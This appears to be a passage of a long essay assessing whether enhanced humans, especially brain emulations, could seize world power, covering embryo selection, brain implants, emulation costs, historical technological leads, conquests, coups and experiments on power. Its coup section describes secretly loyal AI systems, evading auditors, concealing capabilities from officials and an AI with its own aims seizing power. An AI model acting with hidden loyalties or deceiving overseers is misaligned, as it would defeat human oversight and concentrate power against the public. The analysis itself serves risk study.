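The Infinitesimal put the limit lower, at 6 points from ten embryos, because a large study of siblings had found that common variants explain about 14% of the differences in IQ within families. The best score then available explained 4.9%. Nucleus's 19% is higher than that supposed maximum partly because the company corrects for measurement error. It tested its score against a short verbal and numerical reasoning test, which measures ability imprecisely and so weakens any correlation with DNA. The correction is reasonable, since parents care more about ability than about a test result. But if the company is wrong about the test's reliability, its estimate of the gain will also be wrong.

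A score can also predict better in the general population than among siblings. Children from educated families may share both certain genetic variants and a home full of books, and picking up the effect of the books doesn't help a score distinguish between two embryos who would grow up in the same home. Scores can explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, but that figure includes these family effects. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, by Lin, Procopio and colleagues, found a larger drop in accuracy within families than commercial validation work has. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, but all were of European ancestry, and scores usually predict less well for other groups.

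Other companies make similar offers, including Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes experts' doubts about the business. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately pick the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the professional body for fertility doctors, concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use (ASRM, 2025). Its ethics committee's opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), adds that doctors should not use the tests for nonmedical traits at all.

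Even an accurate score leaves each child's result very uncertain. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child chosen from ten embryos with Nucleus's score would be less intelligent than an unselected brother or sister about three times in ten. The best embryo also often doesn't become a child, because it doesn't survive freezing or the pregnancy fails. Gwern modelled these losses with records from two groups of patients, and a gain of about 3 points before losses shrank to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the same proportion is lost today, Nucleus's gain of 7 points would shrink to 1 or 2 for an average patient.

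Even under the most generous projection, a child chosen by embryo selection would have many intellectual equals, which bears on the fear of a single ruler. If a couple whose children would average an IQ of 100 chooses from 1,000 embryos and gains the full 24 points that Shulman and Bostrom project, their child would score 124. About one person in 18 already scores that high or higher. If the couple's children would have averaged 130, the selected child would score 154. If the same scale holds worldwide, about 1.3 million people are already at that level, and the child would share their excellent chances of a brilliant career.

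### Larger genetic gains, and twenty years of waiting

The child also has to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in late 2027 and turn twenty in 2047. By then rivals will have had two decades to copy or improve the method, and the second project's children may well be more intelligent than the first's. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger effects accumulating over several generations.

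They thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could greatly amplify those effects. If a laboratory could turn a woman's skin cells into hundreds of eggs, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five. In his comparison of methods, Gwern thought this was more than five years away and estimated the practical gain at one or two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 IQ points. He expected that if people already using fertility treatment were the only ones to adopt it, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation. They would form a class with an inherited advantage, close to what Hibbard feared would result from wealth and intelligence reinforcing each other.

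Only one genetic method might produce somebody well outside the present human range. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory picks the best embryos, turns their cells into new eggs and sperm, combines those into new embryos and repeats the process. Nobody is born between rounds, so a dozen generations might take about a year. If every round added the 7 IQ points that Nucleus claims for choosing among ten embryos, a dozen would add 84. Real gains would be smaller, because selection uses up the useful variants. The genetic score used to pick embryos might also stop working, since researchers calibrate it on people whose DNA is far less unusual. Gwern guessed that the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million and were more than ten years away, perhaps several decades.

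Even a successful project would have to wait about twenty years for its babies to grow up. It would have trouble keeping its method secret that long, because every cell in a child's body contains the child's full genome. A rival who obtained a few living cells might be able to clone the child. Gwern thought human cloning was probably a small step beyond what laboratories already do with other mammals, but it is illegal in many places and he did not expect anyone to use it on a large scale.

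Editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. The first obstacle is knowing what to edit, because most variants in a polygenic score are markers that people tend to inherit along with the variant that affects the brain. A marker is good enough for choosing an embryo, but changing only the marker has no effect.

The second obstacle is the number of edits needed, because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points, matching the 24-point gain would take 120 correct edits. If each edit carried a 1% risk of serious damage elsewhere in the genome, only about 30% of embryos would escape such damage. Gwern reported that the methods of 2016 and 2017 could make only a few different edits in one embryo. Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid this limit, but he estimated that it would cost up to $1 billion.

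Editing an adult's genes would remove the twenty-year delay, which makes it much more relevant to a sudden takeover, but it is even harder. The editing molecules would have to enter a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons without damaging them. Many of the variants probably matter while the brain is forming, and changing them afterwards would not rebuild it. Neither kind of editing has produced a measured gain in human intelligence.

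### Brain implants

Surgeons can give an adult a brain implant, so implants could in principle have an effect within weeks. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, puts flexible electrode threads into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. Software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements, and a paralysed person can then move a cursor by thinking about it.

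Several participants with Neuralink implants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's published figures. One participant exceeded 10 bits per second in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by pairing letters with imagined finger movements. In the first patient, the implant's threads partly pulled out of the brain after surgery. The company changed its procedure, and the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people.

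Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators allowed the company that month to begin its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask for permission to sell a device. The trial may enroll people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves that control movement. In *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, Moran (2026) described people who use implants at home to communicate at speeds approaching natural conversation.

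These results matter a great deal to people who can't move or speak, but none of the trials has raised anyone's intelligence or set out to. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies, one on controlling computers and robotic arms and one on turning thoughts into words. A third, on restoring sight, has not started in humans, though the company has put a visual implant into a blind cat. Success in all three would give patients abilities that most people already have.

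The data rates are also far below what a mind-expanding link would need. At 10 bits per second, sending a text of a million characters takes about nine days. The connection to the optic nerve that Vinge hoped for would be 100,000 times faster. Current devices also mostly carry information out of the brain, while the scenarios require knowledge or reasoning to come in, a separate problem that faster cursor control doesn't address.

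Connecting a person to a powerful AI through a brain implant is a more likely source of advantage, but the AI would do most of the additional thinking, and anybody with a keyboard can consult it at about the same speed. So whoever owned the best AI would have the lead, with or without an implant. A person with an implant would also depend on its manufacturer for software and repairs, which would put the manufacturer in a stronger position than its customer.

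### What an emulation would need

Emulation could produce a much larger gap, since an emulated person could run faster than a brain and make copies of themselves. It is also the method that needs the most further work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would remember the event or know that it didn't.

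Making a brain emulation requires scanning, modelling and computing. Scanning must capture both how the neurons connect and how they behave. To map the connections, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. To measure behaviour, researchers record from living neurons, which they can do for only a small part of a large brain. The table gives the best results for four animals.

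| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten complete nervous systems | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete adult brains, male and female | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

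In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Teams are now working on volumes ten times as large, but even those are only 2% or 3% of a mouse brain.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, mainly because AI does more of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the same research, projects a price near $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion.

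Time and equipment would be a problem even at that price. Asimov Press reported that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human map is about a thousand times larger, so the same method would need 20,000 microscopes for five years. Newer methods that swell the tissue and photograph it with ordinary light are much faster, but they have so far covered whole mouse brains only at lower resolution. The uncompressed images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or two to three billion one-terabyte drives, and a small group couldn't hide a project of that size.

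Recording is further behind than mapping. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even in the worm. Going from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain is an 86,000-fold increase. The summary puts past growth in data collection at about fivefold per decade, and at that rate the increase would take 70 years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years, which would shorten the time to about 40 years. Physical limits may prevent the increase, because electrodes and light can reach only a limited amount of living tissue without harming it.

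Modellers therefore hope to work out how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry. They would learn the rules in small animals, where they can measure everything, and apply them to larger brains. Nobody knows yet which details matter. Hormones, the supporting cells around neurons and the chemicals that change a whole region's activity may all be necessary, and most models leave them out. The 2026 fly model that walks and grooms in a simulated body would fall short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal emulation, because its connections don't grow, weaken and disappear with experience as a real brain's do. An emulated engineer whose connections were also fixed could remember her old job but couldn't learn a new one or redesign her own mind.

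Computing is the smallest of the three problems, but it matters for the speed of a takeover. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If a human neuron needs the same, emulating one person would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. A leading AI chip has 288 gigabytes, so one emulated person running at ordinary human speed would need between 4,500 and 9,000 chips. The largest AI companies have many more than that, but a thousand copies would need several million. Running a copy a thousand times faster is harder than adding chips, because the main limits are memory and the connections between chips, and signals would also have to pass between chips a thousand times faster. The fast workforces that Salamon and Shulman describe therefore depend on engineers greatly reducing the computing needed by trimming unnecessary detail, as Hanson expected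 they would.

An emulation's size would also slow its theft. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a thief would need 12 to 24 days to copy one person, which gives a careful owner time to notice. Stealing the method would be much quicker, but the thief would then have to repeat the scan.

Scanning requires a brain that is already dead, so an ambitious founder would have to die for a procedure that nobody could test on that particular brain beforehand. The first volunteers might well be terminally ill patients with no interest in ruling anyone. In that case, whoever ran the computers would hold the power at first.

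According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons should be possible within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human emulation would cost more than $10 billion and require an alliance of governments, charities and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. AI could shorten that considerably by designing better microscopes and models, but someone would still have to run the experiments to get the missing measurements.

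### Why AI developers might benefit first

Work on brain emulation may also help AI developers build superhuman AI first. Emulating a particular person requires modeling nearly the whole brain, including the connections that hold that person's memories. But a researcher might need only a small piece of cortex, or a good model of a mouse brain, to discover how brains learn so much from so few examples. Such partial results would arrive years before a complete human emulation, and AI developers could use them immediately. According to this objection, each step towards an enhanced human also brings superhuman AI closer, and superhuman AI is already fewer steps away.

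The field's own plans give some support to the idea that emulation research could help engineers borrow from the brain. The first goal for small animals is to learn the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour, and engineers would want the same rules. The summary lists reverse-engineering evolution's solutions to hard computing problems as one reason to pursue emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues mention AI systems with a more brain-like architecture, which some people hope would be easier to align with human values.

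AI companies built today's systems without a wiring map of even a mouse brain, and current AI designs differ fundamentally from brains. By the time a mouse map exists, these companies may have little left to learn from it. So far, AI has done more to help brain mapping than the reverse, by cutting the cost of tracing neurons. The objection that brain mapping could speed up AI development was more important in 2008, when it was still unclear which technology would come first.

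Brain research that could also help people build AI is a serious problem for MIRI's plan to stop AI development and enhance humans instead. A ban on large AI training runs wouldn't stop neuroscientists from publishing their findings, and the longer the halt lasted, the more findings a group that broke it could use. Embryo selection avoids this problem because learning which genetic variants are associated with high test scores reveals little about how to build a mind.

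### Comparing the routes

The table compares the methods. The gains for selecting among 5 to 10 embryos and for brain implants are based on measurements, and the other gains are projections.

| Route | Size of gain | Delay before the person can act | People reached at once | Ease of monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from 5 to 10 embryos | About 2.5 to 7 IQ points, less after failed transfers | About 20 years | Anyone using fertility treatment who can pay | Very low, since several companies sell it |
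| Choosing from hundreds of laboratory-made embryos | 15 to 30 IQ points | Years of development, then 20 years | Potentially many | Low |
| Iterated embryo selection | Possibly beyond the present human range | A decade or more of development, then 20 years | A few children at first, later many | Moderate until the first births |
| Editing embryos | Tiny for each edit | Unknown, then 20 years | Potentially many | Low once it is safe |
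| Brain implants | No gain in intelligence so far | Weeks after surgery | One patient at a time, about 30 so far at Neuralink | Moderate, with control in the maker's hands |
| Editing adult brains | Unknown | Unknown, but no childhood | One patient at a time | Moderate |
| Emulation | Potentially enormous, through speed and copying | Probably decades of development, then perhaps days | One person, in as many copies as the hardware allows | High at first |

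Only emulation fits the sudden version of the argument, in which one person gets far ahead before anybody can respond. It could create an enormous gap, the emulated person would be an adult who could act immediately, and the cost of the first scan would keep most rivals out for a while. An implant or an edit that greatly raised an adult's intelligence would also fit, but there is no evidence that either can do so. Iterated embryo selection might create an equally wide gap, but others would have twenty years to respond.

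Ordinary embryo selection fits only the gradual version. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, one customer said she had paid Nucleus about $10,000, which is expensive but well within reach of the upper middle class. A family that gained 7 IQ points in every generation, and whose children always married into families that had done the same, would be 28 points ahead after four generations, or roughly a century. Wealthy families could widen that gap by also paying for better schools. The result would be a hereditary upper class with thousands of members competing with one another, and society would have had a century to subsidise the tests for everyone else.

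## The historical record of technological leads and seizures of power

To rule the world, an enhanced person or the group behind them would have to get far ahead of every rival and then use that lead to control people against their will. Nobody has yet gained such a lead through emulation. But governments and companies have raced to develop many other technologies, and small groups have often seized power without enhancement.

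### How long the leaders of past races stayed ahead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both pursued for military advantage or prestige. The table lists the first three countries to develop each technology and the approximate time between the first and the second.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
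| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
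| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

Half of the gaps are four months or less, and the other half are three years or more. If takeoff lasts three weeks, even the shortest gap would let the leader finish before the follower began. A ten-year takeoff would last longer than any of the gaps. Bostrom thought the outcome of a takeoff lasting about a year was uncertain, since a six-month lead may be enough if progress speeds up towards the end.

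The length of each gap depends on what counts as success. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb ends in November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a design comparable to the American one. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb to use any fusion in August 1953, nine months after the American test.

The two superpowers were also unusually well matched. The third country to succeed was 5 to 42 years behind the first. The first emulation project could keep its lead for years if it has only one serious rival and that rival fails.

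Technological leads once lasted much longer. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed it. Faster travel and communication have since made such monopolies shorter, but secrecy still works for some inventions. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently and announced them in 1976 and 1978. Britain did not dominate anyone as a result, so a lead of several years in an important technology can make little difference to who holds power.

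Published American material and espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up on the atomic bomb. In 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the weapon. According to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, Stalin decided to copy the American method as closely as possible because he thought it would be fastest and most reliable. Spies supplied bomb designs and other details that the published material left out. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the Soviet Union's catching up within four years to this espionage. If that is right, better security could have extended the 49-month American lead, since the project leaked heavily. But no security can hide that a weapon works once somebody has used it, and knowing this is enough to encourage rivals to keep trying.

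The people who built the atomic bomb did not control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. They answered to the army, which answered to the president, who answered to an electorate that Bostrom estimated at about a tenth of the world's adults. He expected a brain emulation project to need many specialists and a lot of equipment too, which would make it easier for a government to find than a small AI project. Officials would also see steady progress before the final breakthrough. They might still underestimate the project, just as Roosevelt and Truman both doubted the importance of the Manhattan Project even after it had reached full size.

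### Leads in AI development

Companies are now racing to build the most capable AI. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only a few can compete because development costs so much. The profile cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok-4, the most expensive model at the time.

The number of competitors could shrink further if costs keep rising, or if one company automates its research and pulls ahead. But many more companies could afford to compete if developers rely less on expensive training and more on giving a finished model extra computing time for each answer.

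Outsiders can't easily measure anyone's lead, because companies already use some models without releasing them. An emulation project could hide its progress in the same way, at least until it needed customers.

A leader might be able to dominate even during a gradual AI takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) considers a world that changes like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and puts the chance that one AI project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more. At ten times the normal speed, a three-year lead would be worth thirty years of ordinary progress. This assumes that leads stay as long when everything else speeds up, but faster travel and communication have shortened them in the past. Kokotajlo later added a note that the original argument had made a big mistake, so his 30% deserves little weight.

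### Why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have built up its arsenal and destroyed the industry of any other country that started a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated threatening or launching a first strike.

It did not partly because the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only a few bombs in the first year, and aircraft would have had to carry them past Soviet defences. A commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion thought that losing several cities would have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. An attack would also have been a grave moral wrong. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, adds that the public might not have supported bombing 20 Soviet cities.

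Governments also rarely risk what they already have. Another commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion doubted that American leaders would have taken a bet with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. A country that is already rich and safe has much more to lose than to gain from such a bet.

Bostrom described another problem for any group of conspirators. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 take power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the other 15. Each of the original 100 has a reason to defend the existing rules because they can't be sure of belonging to the last group.

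Most of these restraints would be weaker for an emulated person with a large lead. Better technology might let them disarm other countries without killing anybody, so an attack would do much less harm. Copies made from one saved state would have less reason to fear one another than 60 ambitious colleagues would. The emulated person might still dislike risk, as most people do, but a superorganism that accepted the loss of most of its members would not fear retaliation in the usual way. How much moral reluctance they felt would depend on who was emulated.

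The United States also tried to replace its nuclear monopoly with shared control. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its bombs, and a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes over nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

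Forty years later, Ronald Reagan offered to share a planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Rivals might also disbelieve an emulated person who sincerely wanted to share power, and if they expected a trick, they could attack or rush their own projects.

### Small forces that conquered large societies

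In the nuclear case, a powerful country held back. Kokotajlo studied three early sixteenth-century campaigns in which much weaker groups tried to seize power, and argued that a small force with only modest advantages can take over a large society.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor then sent a force twice as large to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured the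 city.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war. Although an Inca army of about 40,000 was nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Pizarro captured the emperor, Atahualpa, at a meeting he had promised would be peaceful. He collected a huge ransom, executed Atahualpa in 1533 and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies. The Spaniards needed almost another forty years to defeat the last resistance.

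In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan Portugal's seizure of key ports around the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had largely carried it out. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were far richer, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thought that weapons, ships and armour explained only part of this success. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He gave more weight to diplomacy and planning, which the invaders had already practised. The Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Nobody has practised taking over the modern world, but Kokotajlo suggested that superior intelligence might substitute for experience.

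Disease is the most common objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox did as much as arms and strategy to bring about the fall of Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had made considerable progress, that it also killed his allies, and that a large Aztec army still fought hard in the final battle. Afonso had no help from disease. These answers are reasonable for how the conquests began, but disease probably mattered more to how long they lasted, because a population that had lost most of its people would have found it much harder to expel the Spaniards later.

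Critics also point to Cortés's allies. By the final siege, he had between 80 and 200 local warriors for every Spaniard, so he was leading one side of a Mexican war as well as a foreign invasion. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule and did not foresee that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and rule them too. In KatjaGrace's discussion, Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies in the same way. An emulated person might do so more easily, since they would already know how human politics works. But a takeover that needs allies can fail if the allies suspect what will happen to them afterwards, and people today can learn from what happened to Cortés's allies.

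The technological gap may have been larger than Kokotajlo allowed, at least in the Americas. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced horses, steel armour or guns, and they had little time to work out how to fight them. Afonso's case better fits Kokotajlo's claim about modest advantages, but he only wanted ports, and holding a port from the sea is much easier than governing the country behind it.

None of the three conquerors gained lasting personal power. The Spanish crown replaced Cortés and in 1535 sent a viceroy to govern Mexico. Other Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Afonso's rivals at the Portuguese court arranged his removal. The conquests show that a few hundred people can bring down a government, but in each case a larger state at home took most of the gains. To keep power, an emulated conqueror would have to become stronger than their own government and owners as well as the people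 they had conquered.

The British East India Company, a private company, kept its conquests for about a century. Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey for the company in 1757 after persuading the commander of the opposing army, Mir Jafar, to change sides. The company put Mir Jafar on the throne of Bengal and later collected the province's taxes itself. It went on to rule much of India until 1858. This is probably the closest precedent for an emulation company that becomes a government, but the company relied on Indian soldiers, tax collectors and bankers, and the British government took over after many of those soldiers rebelled.

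Superior technology has also failed to bring control. Japan faced much better armed Western fleets in the 1850s, then modernized its army and industry and stayed independent. The United States entered Afghanistan in 2001 with overwhelming military superiority, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

### Coups without collaborators

Seizing a modern government can take fewer people than Cortés had. 80,000 Hours reports that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

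Such tiny forces succeed because everyone else hesitates. Each officer who might resist has to guess whether others will too, and resisting alone could be fatal. The plotters try to make success look certain before their opponents can organise. Some officers stay out because they fear bloodshed, and others because they don't know what is happening until it is over. Afterwards, the new rulers still need thousands of soldiers and officials to come to work. In mature democracies, where those people are much less likely to accept a seizure of power, coups almost never happen.

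Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from this dependence on other people in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argued that even a dictator has always needed many people to fight, administer the state and keep the economy running, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do all this work, one person or a small group could seize power without persuading anybody, even in an established democracy.

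They described three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve their users but are secretly loyal to that person, and these could then spread through the government and army. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. 80,000 Hours adds that an attacker could hack military systems that others had deployed.

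One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* replied that a plotter would be taking an enormous risk, because they would have to trust the AI with weapons and could not easily have other people monitor it. An AI with its own aims could then seize power. This risk may deter a careful plotter, but it offers little protection against a reckless one.

Loyal emulations would remove much of that risk for the plotter. An AI may have motives that nobody understands, whereas an emulation would have the motives of a known person. A project could also test its copies before giving them any power. An emulated plotter who used copies of themselves would not need to trust anyone else. The copies might still change over time or share a hidden fault, but these problems might not appear until after the coup.

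Outsiders could also find it harder to detect secret loyalty in an emulation. A developer has to train an AI to be loyal to one person, and an auditor may find traces of this in the training data. A company that emulates a volunteer who already adores its founder doesn't have to alter anything, so it would leave no such traces, though the auditor could still question the volunteer's friends or test a copy.

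Emulated soldiers would be expensive, however. If each emulation needed 4,500 to 9,000 leading AI chips, as present estimates suggest, a force the size of the one in Dahomey would need 270,000 to 540,000 chips. It would also need robots, drones or other weapons it could operate from a computer. Until it had these, the emulations would have to give orders to human soldiers, who could refuse.

AI would probably automate armies long before anybody could emulate a human being, so the protection that human soldiers provide might already be gone when the first emulation arrived. The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* applies to emulations in principle, but the danger it describes would probably come first from people who control AI.

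### Why power might stay spread out

Taking over one government also falls far short of controlling the world. No country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, less than 1% of the $110 trillion world economy.

A company could in theory grow until it made up nearly all of the economy. If one as large as Walmart doubled every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would make up half of the total after about eight years and 99% after fifteen. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why this is unlikely. To grow faster than everyone else combined, a country or company would probably need to start with more than half of the world's output. It would have to give up profitable trade and stop its discoveries from spreading. Its leaders would also risk teaching factions within their own organisation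 to use the same strategy against them.

In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly that new technologies normally spread, because an invention is worth more when more people use it, and its owner can profit by selling or leasing it. He argued that a small group that kept an invention to itself would usually do research more slowly than everyone else and fall behind. He calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

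A commenter objected that a project doesn't need half of the world's economy, because it could defeat a few armies or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces, which were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's property than to let it rob them. But he thought a company with 0.01% of the world's wealth might end up with 90% if the value of different resources changed very suddenly. Cheap emulation could cause such a change by making skilled labour almost worthless and computer hardware extremely valuable. The main beneficiaries would then be those who already owned the hardware, who might not be the inventors of emulation.

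Nearly everyone has a selfish reason to resist a takeover by one small group. Voters, journalists, generals, billionaires and rival companies would all lose by it, and many of them have the means to stop it. 80,000 Hours also notes that progress may stall before anyone gets far ahead, and that existing laws may be strong enough to prevent a takeover. Scanning a human brain for emulation would be slow and expensive, which would give these opponents plenty of warning.

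They can resist only if they know what is happening. A project could conceal its abilities or use its advantage to mislead officials, and events could move too quickly for elections or courts to respond. 80,000 Hours therefore still ranks extreme concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems.

### How much weight a few cases can bear

Writers chose these examples from a much larger number of races, invasions and coups, mostly because they were famous or successful. Kokotajlo said that he was not a historian and that three cases could not prove anything about AI. But he argued that they were more than a lucky selection, because three men from one small region had conquered much of the known world within a few decades. He had not heard of Afonso when he began, but guessed that a third such conqueror must exist and then found one.

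That is a small successful prediction, but someone who searches for a victory will usually find one. A fair count would include defeats such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés and had much the same weapons and background as him. In 1528 Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. The three victories show that a small force with modest advantages can succeed, but nobody can say how often without a full list of such expeditions.

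None of the six technology races in Bostrom's table gave anyone control of the world, but six races are too few to rule out a substantial chance of that happening. Even if the chance had been 39% in each race, there would have been about a 5% chance that it never happened. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same two countries took part every time and the races influenced one another.

The evidence about technological leads probably applies fairly well to emulation, because an emulation project would still need microscopes, chips, suppliers and staff, and its discoveries could leak in familiar ways. Past cases are a much poorer guide to what would happen once the project had thousands of loyal copies, because there is no historical example of a ruler who could do without other people. Pizarro needed allies, the East India Company needed Indian soldiers, and the plotters in Ghana needed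 the rest of the army to stay in its barracks.

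## Experiments on what power and intelligence do to behaviour

If an enhanced ruler needed nobody else's help, everyone's safety would depend on that ruler's character. Bostrom assumed that his uploaded ruler would be selfish, and Hibbard assumed that power corrupts. Researchers have tested related claims on ordinary people by giving some of them power over others and by comparing how well more and less intelligent people cooperate.

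### Leaders with money to divide

Many studies of power ask people to remember or imagine being powerful, so participants may act as they think the researchers expect. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used real money instead. For their first experiment, they recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and picked 162 of them at random to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points that the researchers later exchanged for cash.

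By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise each follower's pay by 20, or take an extra 50 points and lower the followers' combined pay by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points and lower the followers' combined pay by 180. Both selfish choices lowered the group's total pay, because the followers lost six points for every five the leader gained.

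Each leader had one or three followers and three or four options. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, later used the same design and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who chose a selfish option. The figures for the first experiment are estimates from a statistical model.

| Followers | Options | First experiment | Repeat experiment |
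|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

In the first experiment, extra followers and the extra option each made selfish choices more common. In the repeat, only the extra option did. That effect was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders, whom they had excluded because the leaders' sessions were too small to be properly anonymous. The researchers suggested that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are.

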